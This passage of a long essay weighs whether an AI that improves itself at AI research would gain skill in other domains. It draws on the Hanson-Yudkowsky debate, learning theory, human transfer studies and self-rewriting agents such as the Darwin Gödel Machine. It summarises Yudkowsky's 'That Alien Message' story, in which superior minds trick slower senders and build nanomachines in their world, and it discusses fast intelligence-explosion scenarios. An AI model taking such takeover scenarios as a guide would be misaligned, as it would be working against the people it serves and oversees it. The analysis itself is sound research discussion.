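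A program can practice Go as easily as chess, because the rules are all it needs to simulate the game perfectly and losing a game uses only a little electricity. Both players can also see the whole board, while people in business or war rarely see the whole situation. When DeepMind later built a player for StarCraft II, a video game in which each side's army is partly hidden from the other, it began by training the system on human games.

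Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But people had the same closed system and needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He argued that human knowledge therefore grows slowly as much because people learn slowly as because the subject is difficult. This is a good point, and it probably applies to much of medicine and engineering too. However, AlphaGo Zero needed less time but not less experience, since it played far more games in those three days than anyone could play in a lifetime. A method that needs millions of attempts works well when an attempt takes a second, but it is poorly suited to work like farming, where a person gets perhaps forty harvests in a career.

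A commenter suggested that Hanson might change his mind if there were a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this was the sort of evidence that would be most relevant.

### What language models did to the debate

Language models supplied some of that second kind of evidence. Commenting under Yudkowsky's post a few years later, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. A very simple, standard design with a huge amount of computing power had beaten all sorts of specialised programs without any further training on those programs' tasks.

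In 2023 a forum user went through the roughly 700 pages of the collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky to see whose predictions had done better. The user judged each prediction by whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened. Yudkowsky won on Cyc, which he had dismissed, and by a smaller margin on whether AI would arrive before copies of human brains. Hanson won on computing power and on whether AI systems would converge on similar designs, so that one team's improvements would help others. On computing power, Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as intelligent as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, but actual progress required enormous amounts of hardware. On the clear cases, the user put Hanson slightly ahead.

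The scorer did not think either man had won the argument over the importance of human-made content. AlphaGo Zero supported Yudkowsky's side. But developers had trained GPT-4, then the most general system available, on a significant fraction of everything people have written. The report on PaLM 2, a Google language model, listed 18 authors for work on data, more than for architecture.

One commenter would have given this point to Hanson, because the most useful systems relied so heavily on imitating human experts and mostly did not create new knowledge. This commenter also thought it reasonable to postpone judgement, since the intelligence explosion both men were arguing about had not happened. Another thought the scorer had misread Hanson, and that his theory implied engineers would have to build each skill separately, so a single general design with more hardware should not have worked at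 all. A third suggested that developers were using vast amounts of data to find the right algorithm by brute force, and added that the human brain shows a better way is possible, though people might not be able to find it.

These commenters disagree partly because they classify the same things differently. The third counts a model's weights as part of its algorithm, whereas Hanson would probably classify most of what the weights hold as content. The notes in Issawiki's *Architecture* avoid this confusion by separating the learning algorithm that programmers write from everything the algorithm discovers when it runs. The algorithm can be short and simple even if it discovers a vast amount of detail.

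Language models support part of each view. They learned the content of law, chemistry and cookery through one fairly simple method, without a separate design for each field, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But people had spent centuries producing that content before any model was trained on it, which is closer to Hanson's view. The training also resembles the exception Hanson made for brain scans, because the models became broadly competent after receiving human content in bulk.

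The comment about imitation describes the systems of 2023. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. This weakens the case that AI can only repeat what people know. But the method has worked best where a program can check the answers quickly, as in Go. Its results don't yet show what a learner can do when it has neither human records nor a quick and easy way to practice.

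### Space colonisation

Participants in a later forum discussion argued about that missing case directly. They were debating whether Yudkowsky had failed in his attempt to make philosophy precise enough to write programs from. One sceptic said he had, because people like Yudkowsky assumed that the world is mostly homogeneous. If that were so, anyone who became extremely good at learning one part of the world would find it easy to move into the rest.

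A defender of recursive self-improvement asked a sceptic for a domain where it would not work. The sceptic offered farming, law enforcement, war, legislation, chip manufacture, space colonisation and cargo trucking. The defender answered that farming happens in the same reality as everything else, and that anyone can watch farmers, read about their methods, try farming and run experiments. A second defender said that colonising space obviously includes everything else on the list, so the examples were weak evidence against generalisation across domains. The sceptic replied that the second defender was not colonising space, and that recursive self-improvement was supposed to work there without any experience of it. The second defender worked on statistics, physics and signal processing, and thought that these generalised very well. The sceptic asked whether anyone could learn from physics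 how to run a company.

The defender is right that the same methods of investigation work everywhere or nearly everywhere. But watching farmers and trying to farm both give a system experience of farming. The reply therefore supports learning transfer, but gives no reason to think that a system could farm well before it had any such experience. The defender also assumes that the learner has the time and the land.

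The sceptic describes a more extreme theory than the one Yudkowsky defended in 2011. His AI would start with almost no knowledge, but it would read the internet and observe the world before it did anything impressive. The criticism is fairer when applied to the timetable, because if the AI has only weeks, it has to manage without any experience that takes longer to collect and isn't already recorded.

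Space colonisation is a good test because nobody has experience of the whole of it. Some parts need little experience. Engineers could calculate a path to the Moon before anything had flown there, because the laws of motion derived from falling objects and planets also hold for spacecraft. The world is homogeneous in that part of the problem, so a system that had learned physics well would have a useful skill on its first day. Colonising space also includes farming, trucking, legislation and chip manufacture, as the defender's side pointed out, and people have plenty of records of all four on Earth.

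It is hard to predict how the parts of a system will behave together somewhere new. A greenhouse on Mars would have to recycle its air and water for years, in weaker gravity, while the people who depend on it get bored, fall ill and quarrel about the rules. Agronomy and law are relevant, but they developed in places where a failed crop could be replaced from elsewhere and an unhappy citizen could leave. A very good learner could use the records of submarines and Antarctic bases to predict many of the problems, but it would have to discover the rest as they happened. It would probably learn more from the first failed greenhouse than a human crew would.

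## What mathematics says about learning without experience of a domain

Mathematicians can work out how much experience a learner needs if they define both the learner and its world. Where those definitions fit, the answers apply to a system produced by many rounds of self-improvement as much as to today's systems.

### No free lunch

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the original "no free lunch" theorem, which is about learning from examples. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem about search, or finding the best of many options. Roughly, every method does equally well on average across all possible problems.

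Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. An unknown rule determines which kinds are tasty, and there are 256 possible rules. A learner has tasted six of the eight kinds and has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible combinations of answers. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds in one combination, about one kind in two combinations, and about neither in the last. On average it gets one of the two right, as it would by tossing a coin. A learner that predicted the opposite of what its experience suggested would do just as well.

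Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the theorem for search as an equation:

Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, B)

When any two methods, A and B, have tried the same number of different options, their expected scores are equal on average over all possible problems. If A beats B on some problems, B must therefore beat A by the same total amount on the rest. For example, walking downhill is no better than walking uphill for finding the lowest point in a landscape, averaged over all landscapes.

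The theorem does not rule out a system that gets better at everything, because it weights all possible problems equally and nearly all of them have no pattern. Weighting all 256 oatmeal rules equally means assuming that each untasted bowl is a coin toss, whatever the other bowls were like. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who described this as a universe in which learning is impossible. People could not learn to farm or program there, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that transfer fails between fields that people do manage to learn.

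Wolpert agrees that the theorem doesn't show the world to be like this, but he thinks the usual reply is too quick. Knowing that the world is not a uniform draw from all possible problems doesn't tell anyone which method suits it. A method's expected score in a particular world is

Σ_f P(f) × E(Φ | f, m, A)

where P(f) is the probability that this world presents problem f. P(f) describes only the world, and the other factor describes only how the method does on each problem. A method does well if it scores highly on the problems that actually come up, and Wolpert wants anyone who recommends a method to defend an assumption about which problems those are. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has not justified his own starting point, a uniform probability over problems, and that it isn't even clear what such a probability means.

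A weaker result needs no averaging. Every method that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well, so no method of this kind is a universal learner. But many standard methods also take a model, which is a set of assumptions about the problem. Mathematicians can show that such a method makes good use of whatever model it receives. This is fairly close to Yudkowsky's "master trick" for acquiring content. The general procedure carries over from field to field, but someone has to supply the assumptions each time.

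A discovery in AI research can therefore help in several fields if they share regularities. Programming, chemistry and farming probably do, since similar things usually behave alike in all three, and a few causes often account for most of the variation. But a system that develops its learning method on programs has tested it only on programming problems, and some of the regularities in programs are unusual. For example, code normally produces the same output whenever it runs on the same input, but a field sown with the same seed may produce a different crop.

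### Solomonoff's ideal learner

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a learner that assumes only that a computer program could calculate the probabilities of what it sees. The learner watches a sequence of bits, each 0 or 1, and gives a probability for the next one. It considers every program that might be producing the sequence. A program that is L bits long gets a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler explanations count for more. The learner drops the programs that contradict what it has seen and predicts with the weighted average of the rest.

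Solomonoff later proved a limit on this learner's total error, which Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives in this form:

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the source. The error at each step is the gap between the learner's probability and the true one, and the total is the sum of the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence. The formula leaves out a constant that matters. If K is 1,000, the total is at most about 347. The learner could be wrong by ten percentage points, a squared error of 0.01, on about 34,700 occasions, and after that its predictions would have to match the true probabilities exactly. For a sequence with no randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit of about 1.4 wrong guesses per bit of K, or about 1,400 here.

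The proof relies on the true source being one of the explanations in the learner's average, with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. The learner therefore gives any sequence at least 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability. On a logarithmic scale, the learner's probability is never more than K × ln 2 below the true one, and the total squared error is at most half of that. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) covers learners with other starting weights. If a learner gives the truth a starting weight w, the limit depends on ln(1/w), which is zero if the learner was certain of the truth from the start. How well a learner does in a new domain thus depends on how much weight it already gave to the right account of that domain.

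This gives a fairly exact meaning to transfer. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe how a particular farm behaves, but only 200 bits for a learner that can consult what it knows of botany, weather and bookkeeping. The limit on its total error falls from 347 to about 69. Transfer is the shortening of what remains to be learned:

transfer = K(farm) − K(farm | knowledge from other domains) = 1,000 − 200 = 800 bits

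If the learner's other knowledge left nothing about the farm to describe, it would farm well from the first day, which is skill transfer. With 200 bits left to describe, it can learn the farm sooner, but it has to get those bits from the farm or from someone who knows it. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* applies the same idea to a learner partway through a sequence, whose remaining errors depend on how many more bits are needed to describe the source, given what the learner has already seen.

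Under this definition, the ideal learner has already drawn every conclusion that its data support, so self-improvement alone would bring it almost no transfer. If it rewrote its own code without collecting new data, the description of the farm would get shorter by at most the length of the instructions for the rewrite. But real systems miss much of what their data imply, so they could gain a lot by rewriting themselves to miss less.

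Nobody can build the ideal learner, because computing its average requires knowing which programs will print another bit and which will run forever without printing one. No general procedure can determine this in every case. According to *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011), the ideal is computable only in the limit. An engineer can get closer to it by running more programs for longer, but can't tell how close the result is. Trying every possibility is also infeasible, since there are about 10³⁰¹ different strings of 1,000 bits. AI researchers, human or automated, therefore have a lot of room to find better approximations, and tests of learning in unfamiliar settings, such as ARC-AGI-3, are one way to measure their progress.

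The constant that the formula ignores comes from the choice of programming language, which can itself encode prior knowledge. For example, a language with a single short command for "ordinary wheat farm" makes every wheat farm quick to describe. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the ideal learner eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice of language. But the constant could be much larger than K, so this result is not much help to someone forecasting a take-off of a few months.

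The limit also requires the whole sequence to come from a computable source. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study sequences in which only some bits follow a computable pattern, as when every second bit repeats the one before it. Earlier work had shown that the learner's error on the patterned bits shrinks to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some patterns it shrinks so slowly that the errors add up without limit. The total of the squared errors is limited, but the limit they prove grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern, rather than in proportion to it. A pattern mixed with events that no program describes could therefore take far longer to learn than the original limit suggests, though a weak guarantee doesn't prove that learning is slow.

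### Related tasks and distant domains

Solomonoff's learner gets its starting weights from the lengths of programs. A more practical learner could get them from experience of similar tasks. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, analysed a learner that meets many tasks from one "environment" and uses them to find features, the aspects of the input that are worth attending to. Face recognition is one of his examples. Learning to recognise each new person is a separate task, but the same features of faces are useful for all of them. He found that the number of examples needed for each task is

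m = O(k + W/n)

where n is the number of tasks learned together, k is the number of features, and W measures how complicated the collection of possible features is. The O means that the formula is correct up to a constant factor. Set that factor to 1 for simplicity, and let k be 10 and W be 10,000. A learner with one task needs 10,010 examples. With a hundred tasks it needs 110 for each, and with a thousand it needs 20, because the tasks share the cost of finding the features. The number never falls below 10. Baxter also proved that features learned from enough tasks, at most on the order of W, will work well on new tasks from the same environment.

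Learning transfer is the best support that the mathematics offers for a broadly capable system. Someone who has trained a learner on thousands of varied tasks has good reason to expect it to learn the next one from a few examples, provided that task comes from the same environment. Training on thousands of programming tasks therefore justifies confidence about the next programming task. For the guarantee to cover farming, the environment must include tasks like farming, so the training must already be broad.

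Baxter admits that it isn't always clear whether a task belongs with the others. Grouping unrelated tasks can make learning worse (negative transfer), and he cites experiments in which it did. Solomonoff's learner hardly has this problem, because it can ignore irrelevant knowledge with almost no loss in performance. Real learners are more easily misled, so negative transfer is possible for them.

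Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a theorem in 2010 about a learner that has to use its old rule in a new domain. In simplified form:

error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + d/2 + λ

The distance d, which runs from 0 to 2, measures how differently the rules available to the learner can behave on inputs from the two domains. λ is the combined error, over both domains, of the single rule that does best on the two together. Suppose a system spots blight in photographs of potato leaves with an error of 5%, and a grower tries it on tomatoes. If d is 0.2 and λ is 3%, its error on tomatoes is at most 5 + 10 + 3 = 18%. More practice on potatoes can reduce only the 5%, so the bound for tomatoes would still be 13% even if the system never made a mistake on potatoes.

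The theorem doesn't prove that gains in one domain fail to carry over to another, because a system might do much better than its guarantee, and a redesign that gave it better features might also bring the two domains closer together. But nobody can estimate d without some photographs of tomatoes, or λ without knowing which of the tomatoes had blight, so a system with no experience of tomatoes can't find out whether its guarantee is useful. The theorem also assumes that both domains involve the same kind of input and the same kind of question, which is reasonable for two crops but much less so for programming and farming.

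### Rewriting only what one can prove

*Gödel Machines*, a 2003 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a learner that, unlike these, redesigns itself. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with a goal, written as a formula for what counts as success, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its original software and, as Schmidhuber put it in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), "whatever is known about the (probabilistic) environment". A search program then goes through possible new programs, each paired with a possible proof. When it finds a valid proof that switching to the new program will serve the goal better, the machine switches. The new program may also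 replace the search program.

Schmidhuber proved that each such rewrite is globally optimal. Before it switches, the machine has to prove that switching now is better than continuing to search for another rewrite, so it can't accept a small gain when it could prove that waiting would be better. This is about as strong a result as one could want for recursive self-improvement, but it holds only relative to the axioms.

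The machine can prove that one sorting program needs fewer steps than another because its axioms describe the processor. To prove that a new irrigation schedule will raise the yield, it needs premises about soil, roots and rain. If the axioms don't mention soil, then in general no proof about the yield exists, and a faster search would not find one. If the axioms are wrong about soil, the machine may prove that a harmful schedule is useful. It could run a field trial first, provided it could prove the trial worthwhile, but what it learned would be experience of farming.

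In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people will not find one either. This is right about proofs, but people rarely wait for proofs. An engineer tries a change that looks promising and keeps it if the results improve. Engineers can find improvements this way that nobody can prove in advance, but they also make mistakes and need somewhere to test their changes.

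### The falling apple

All this leaves open how much data a superintelligence would need in practice. Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that it would need very little. His story is set in a world like ours where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, either much brighter or much dimmer, and people realise that they are receiving bits. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid. After ten years of study, the best scientists on Earth have two theories left. The grid may be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may represent a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to fixed rules.

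Then a second grid begins to arrive, and its first 128 bits fit the projection theory but not the leading automaton theories. Over many further grids, people work out much of the senders' physics. The senders are slow and not very bright. When the senders finally make conversation possible, the humans trick their way onto the senders' internet, and within three of the senders' days they are building nanomachines in the senders' world.

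Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein was far from using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with something reveals nothing about it. But he thinks these limits are far above anything people achieve.

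He has a point about the number of bits. A single webcam frame contains millions of them, and the laws of physics can be stated briefly. But the bits help only to the extent that they depend on what the learner wants to know. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that a 400-megapixel photograph is of little use if the lens cap was left on.

titotal grants that a few frames would reveal a lot. From the way the markings on a turning apple shift, a superintelligence could infer that there are solid objects in three dimensions, and from a few more frames that the apple accelerates at a constant rate. After that, each frame mostly repeats the others. Nothing in the film shows that masses attract each other. If two apples fall side by side, they drop at the same rate and don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against Newton to anyone who doesn't know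 about the Earth. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the viewer has to suppose that an object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple is just out of shot. It is simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

The gravitational attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple roughly ten billion times as hard. In a perfect vacuum, each apple would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of this because of an arithmetic slip, but a webcam couldn't detect either movement.) Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure such a force. The evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory was even harder to get. It included a discrepancy in Mercury's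 orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers found with telescopes over a very long time.

titotal also points out that the apple and the grass in the essay's illustrations are computer graphics, and that the software behind them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. No amount of intelligence could correctly deduce from those pictures that general relativity governs the scene, because it doesn't.

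Yudkowsky and titotal are partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity, and titotal argues that it wouldn't have good reason to believe the theory. titotal is right, but Yudkowsky's claim may well be true too. Solomonoff's learner considers every computable theory before it sees any data, and the spaceship that titotal offers as a rival explanation is close to the thought experiment that led Einstein to general relativity. But a farmer needs to know which theory is correct, and so does an AI in a take-off. In Yudkowsky's story, ten years of brilliant work narrowed the possibilities to two theories, and a couple of minutes of new data distinguished between them. The third grid then forced a major revision. Later, the humans learned a lot from the senders' physics papers, which reported experiments that the senders had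 already done.

titotal's viewer, which knows nothing except a few frames, is also far worse off than any real AI would be. titotal says so, and expects an AI to work out the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same experimental results. An AI with a library could derive a great many facts that nobody has yet derived, such as a flaw in a published proof. Better reasoning helps with these in every field, with no new experience.

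Other facts don't follow from what is already on record, so somebody has to observe them. The strength of gravity was one of these until people measured it.

The boundary between what can be computed and what must be measured can move. How a protein folds follows from known physics, but the calculation is so long that biologists mostly measured the shapes instead, until AI systems trained on those measurements learned to predict many of them. Further progress in AI research would probably let scientists predict more of what they now have to measure, which is one way for its gains to reach other sciences.

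When facts have to be observed, the rate at which observations supply information limits how fast anyone can learn them. In the farming example, 200 bits were left over. If the only observation is whether each year's harvest was good or bad, it supplies at most one bit a year, so any learner would need at least 200 years on average to get those 200 bits. A thousand soil sensors would supply far more than 200 bits in a day, although sensors in the same field mostly duplicate each other's readings.

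## What human minds show about general ability and transfer

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how ability in one field relates to ability in another. They have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but that training at one skill rarely makes people better at a very different one. These two findings are among their best known, and they seem to conflict.

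### Scores that rise and fall together

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell one pitch from another. For each pair he calculated a correlation, which is 0 if two scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. All the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40 between pitch and musical talent to 0.83 between classics and French. Spearman concluded that each score depends on a general factor, which he called g, and a factor specific to that subject.

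Researchers have since found the same pattern in almost every large and varied set of mental tests. Two tests from a modern intelligence battery typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.6, and g accounts for roughly 40 to 50% of the variation in scores. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala cites studies in which cognitive ability predicted school results, job performance and how well people learned from experience at work. A system that could raise its own equivalent of g might therefore learn every new field faster.

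### Chess lessons and arithmetic

In 1901, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested whether practice at one task improves performance on others. Participants practised estimating the areas of rectangles until they were much better at it, but they improved far less at estimating the areas of other shapes and sizes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only to the extent that the new task shares elements with the old one.

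Later studies mostly support this. Sala and Gobet (2017) reported that near transfer, between closely related subjects such as analytic geometry and calculus, is common, but far transfer, such as from Latin to mathematics, is rare. In the 1980s, for example, researchers taught children the programming language LOGO in the hope of improving their reasoning, but it didn't work.

A typical study tests children before and after a course of lessons and compares them with children who had no lessons. This comparison is weak because any new activity brings attention, excitement and an expectation of doing better. Careful researchers therefore add an active control group, which gets a different new activity.

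In 2016 the same two psychologists combined 24 studies of chess lessons. They found an average benefit to school and cognitive skills of about 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. But hardly any of the studies had an active control group. In their own experiment with 233 children, one group had 25 hours of chess, another played draughts and a third carried on as usual. Afterwards there was no significant difference between the groups in mathematical problem-solving.

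One analysis of music lessons covered 54 studies and almost 7,000 children. The benefit was about 0.2 standard deviations in studies with neither random allocation nor an active control group, and about zero in better-designed ones. Other researchers reanalyzed the same data in *Near and far transfer* and found a significant benefit. They object that the original analysis left out tests of near transfer for some groups but not for others, though they accept that far transfer is rare.

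Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children* combined 41 studies, with 2,375 children, of training in working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. Training improved scores on memory tests, and more so when the test resembled the training. Trained children did no better than active control groups on intelligence, mathematics or language, even though working memory looks like the most promising thing to train because nearly every task uses it. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) then pooled the existing meta-analyses, including those on video games, music and chess. The effect on skills unlike those trained was zero after correcting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

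Schooling is a partial exception. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. But school lasts for years and covers many subjects, so it is more like training a model on many domains than on programming alone.

Most of these studies measure only skill transfer, because the children take the tests soon after the lessons end. A child who learned no arithmetic from chess, but could now learn it faster, would count as showing no transfer. There is some evidence of learning transfer between related skills. Sotala cites a study in which children who already played one instrument learned another faster, perhaps because they could read music without thinking.

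### Why both findings can be true

A simple model shows how abilities can go together without one producing another. Suppose that

score on a test = 0.7 × g + 0.71 × s

where s is a skill that only this test uses, and people's g and their various specific skills are independent of each other. Measured in standard deviations, programming and arithmetic scores then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Now everyone takes a programming course that adds 1 to their specific skill at programming. Programming scores rise by 0.71, arithmetic scores stay where they were, and the correlation is still 0.49. The same could happen with AI models, whose benchmark scores also yield a general factor.

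g may not reflect a single ability. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small, independent abilities and the tests shared some of them. If the mind works this way, training would carry over from one task to another only through the abilities both use, much as Thorndike and Woodworth thought.

How far a self-improving AI's gains carry over to other domains depends largely on what it changes. Giving the same network more practice at programming is like sending a child on a course, and the human studies give little reason to expect much benefit in other domains. Finding a better way to learn is more like raising general ability (g). The training studies provide little evidence about that, because even the children who practised most kept the same basic learning mechanisms.

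### What experts know

A 1973 study by William Chase and Herbert Simon suggests why expert skill is so specific. They showed a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, all three placed only a few and the master did no better than the beginner, though later studies with more players found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards. Chase and Simon proposed that a master has learned to recognise a huge number of groups of pieces, few of which occur by chance.

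Sotala describes expertise in other fields in much the same way. One of his examples is a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed. He didn't know that the house had a basement, or that the fire was in it. But the room was too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire, and water had little effect. Such intuition needs feedback as well as practice. In a list that Sotala quotes, weather forecasters, who soon find out whether it rained, perform well, as do livestock judges and soil judges. Stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly, although they too may have years of experience.

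Sotala then asks how far AI could surpass human experts, considering simulation and pattern recognition separately. When people mentally simulate events, they usually manage about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory is limited. A computer model can have thousands of variables. He thinks even a modest improvement could help a lot, and points to "superforecasters", the best participants in a large forecasting contest. They predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead, mostly without being specialists in the subject. One of them, asked to estimate whether investigators would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains, started by reading about how polonium tests work. He could use the same method on almost any question, but he still needed specific knowledge about polonium to answer this one.

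Sotala agrees that expertise requires feedback but doesn't think it always requires live practice. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They predict each of a grandmaster's moves and then check it. An AI could test its predictions about people against recorded conversations in the same way. It couldn't rely on simulated people, because a simulation contains only what the AI already believes about people. The success of language models since 2017 has strengthened this argument, which applies only where such records exist.

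### From chimpanzees to people

Evolution changed the learner itself, which no training study does. People and chimpanzees had a common ancestor some six or seven million years ago, and a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yet people have walked on the Moon, even though natural selection never favored skill at spaceflight.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares chimpanzees and humans to argue for a fast intelligence explosion. Natural selection can change something as simple as brain size quickly, so if size were all that mattered, going from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence should have taken much less time. He infers that the brain's "software" improved as well. He also infers that steady gains in intelligence don't always require exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase in brain size was enough.

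If he is right, a fairly modest redesign made humans competent in domains that played no part in their evolution. This may be the best evidence that a better learner is better at nearly everything. But it is evidence that the ability to learn transfers, not that skills do, since pilots still need flying lessons. Early humans also had to find food, make tools and outwit rivals, which is more varied work than AI research, so their example doesn't show that selection for one job would produce the same breadth.

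The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a different explanation in a written debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021. He thought it unlikely that the basic workings of the brain had changed much in so short a time. He pointed instead to bigger brains, many small adaptations for learning from others, such as infants' attention to language, and the rich culture in which children grow up. On this view, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence, but evolution never directed it at skills like making technology. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding 2020) argues that the leap has been gradual and is still accelerating. Early humans could presumably have learned modern science if someone had taught it to them.

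Ngo argued that culture can't give AI the same sudden boost, because developers train AI systems on it from the start. He also expected transfer to be hard for a system trained only to answer questions, even if it answered them as well as a person. He thought getting it to match people at other real-world tasks would be closer to teaching chimpanzees science than to teaching an adult a new subject. Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, doubted this because she thought predicting the world and influencing it probably have much more in common than science and chimpanzee survival do.

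In a later live conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky agreed that AI would lack this factor but said it would have others. He said human brains "don't scale and mesh", whereas developers could plausibly run more and more of an AI. He also thought culture was one example of a threshold beyond which progress speeds up, and that AI would probably have strange thresholds of its own. Ngo answered that people would smooth most of them out by doing whatever the AI couldn't yet do.

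Carl Shulman, who commented on Ngo's written case, suggested that a lower error rate could produce a large improvement in many domains at once. If a task takes 100 steps and a system has a 1% chance of getting each step wrong, it completes the task without a mistake 37% of the time. If the chance is only 0.1%, it succeeds 90% of the time. An improvement like this could help with programming, engineering and management.

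Yudkowsky's reply is reasonable, but it shifts the argument away from chimpanzees. The advantages he names come from computers, and someone would still have to show that they lead to wider competence, not just more of the same work. His position is also hard to check because he declined to describe in detail how he thought general intelligence works, fearing that a correct account would help people build it.

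Nobody has settled how much of humans' rapid progress is due to culture. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that evolution was wasteful because animals could pass on very little of what they learned, and that humans advanced rapidly once culture removed this limit. A reply, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, objects that many species have found ways around the limit, so it would be surprising if such a large and easy gain had stayed available for so long.

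### What people cannot do to themselves

People can't alter their own brains, test the result and go back to the old version if it fails. In a discussion with Bensinger and Tallinn, Yudkowsky imagined the mathematician John von Neumann thinking very fast, with access to his own source code and the ability to try out different versions of himself. Yudkowsky thought von Neumann could very likely turn himself into a superintelligence. Even if he is right, von Neumann was already brilliant in several fields, so the example is weak evidence about a system that is good only at AI research.

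Biology also limits human learning in ways that needn't apply to machines. Sotala mentions the width of the birth canal and the energy a brain uses, and sees no obvious reason why the benefits of greater intelligence should run out where these limits happen to stop us.

People cannot copy what they have learned directly into someone else. Every new surgeon needs years of training, but a company can copy a trained network in minutes. If one copy learns to farm, the company can install its weights on a thousand other farms. Poor transfer between domains is therefore less of a problem for an AI company than for people, because only one copy has to learn each domain. But if one copy has learned to farm and another has learned surgery, combining both skills in a single network may take further training.

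## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

Several groups have built agents that rewrite their own code and test each new version, some for days at a time. In 2026 a few of these groups tested their improved agents on a different kind of work.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would help. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others, tests its rewrites instead. It begins with one coding agent, made of a language model and a harness. The agent edits a copy of its own harness, and the system tests the copy on programming tasks and archives it with its score. Each later round starts from an agent in the archive, not necessarily the current best, because modifying a mediocre agent can eventually produce an excellent one.

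The tasks came from Polyglot, a benchmark in which the agent gets a code repository and a description of the change to make. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80 rounds raised the DGM's success rate from 14% to 38% on 50 practice tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, most of which the DGM had not practised on.

These gains also made the DGM better at modifying itself, because an agent that gets better at changing other people's code can apply the same skill to its own. In Chalmers's terms, the ability that amplifies itself (G) and the ability people care about (H) were the same, so gains did not have to carry over from one to the other. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with poetry, where agents selected for writing the best poems would not necessarily be better at editing their own code.

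The DGM also had one part it couldn't change, a step that used the latest results and the agent's code to produce an instruction about what to improve next. People had written this step with coding in mind. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same system on two other kinds of task, its median score was 0.0 on both. It reached 0.590 on one and 0.348 on the other only after they rewrote the step by hand for those tasks.

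### Hyperagents

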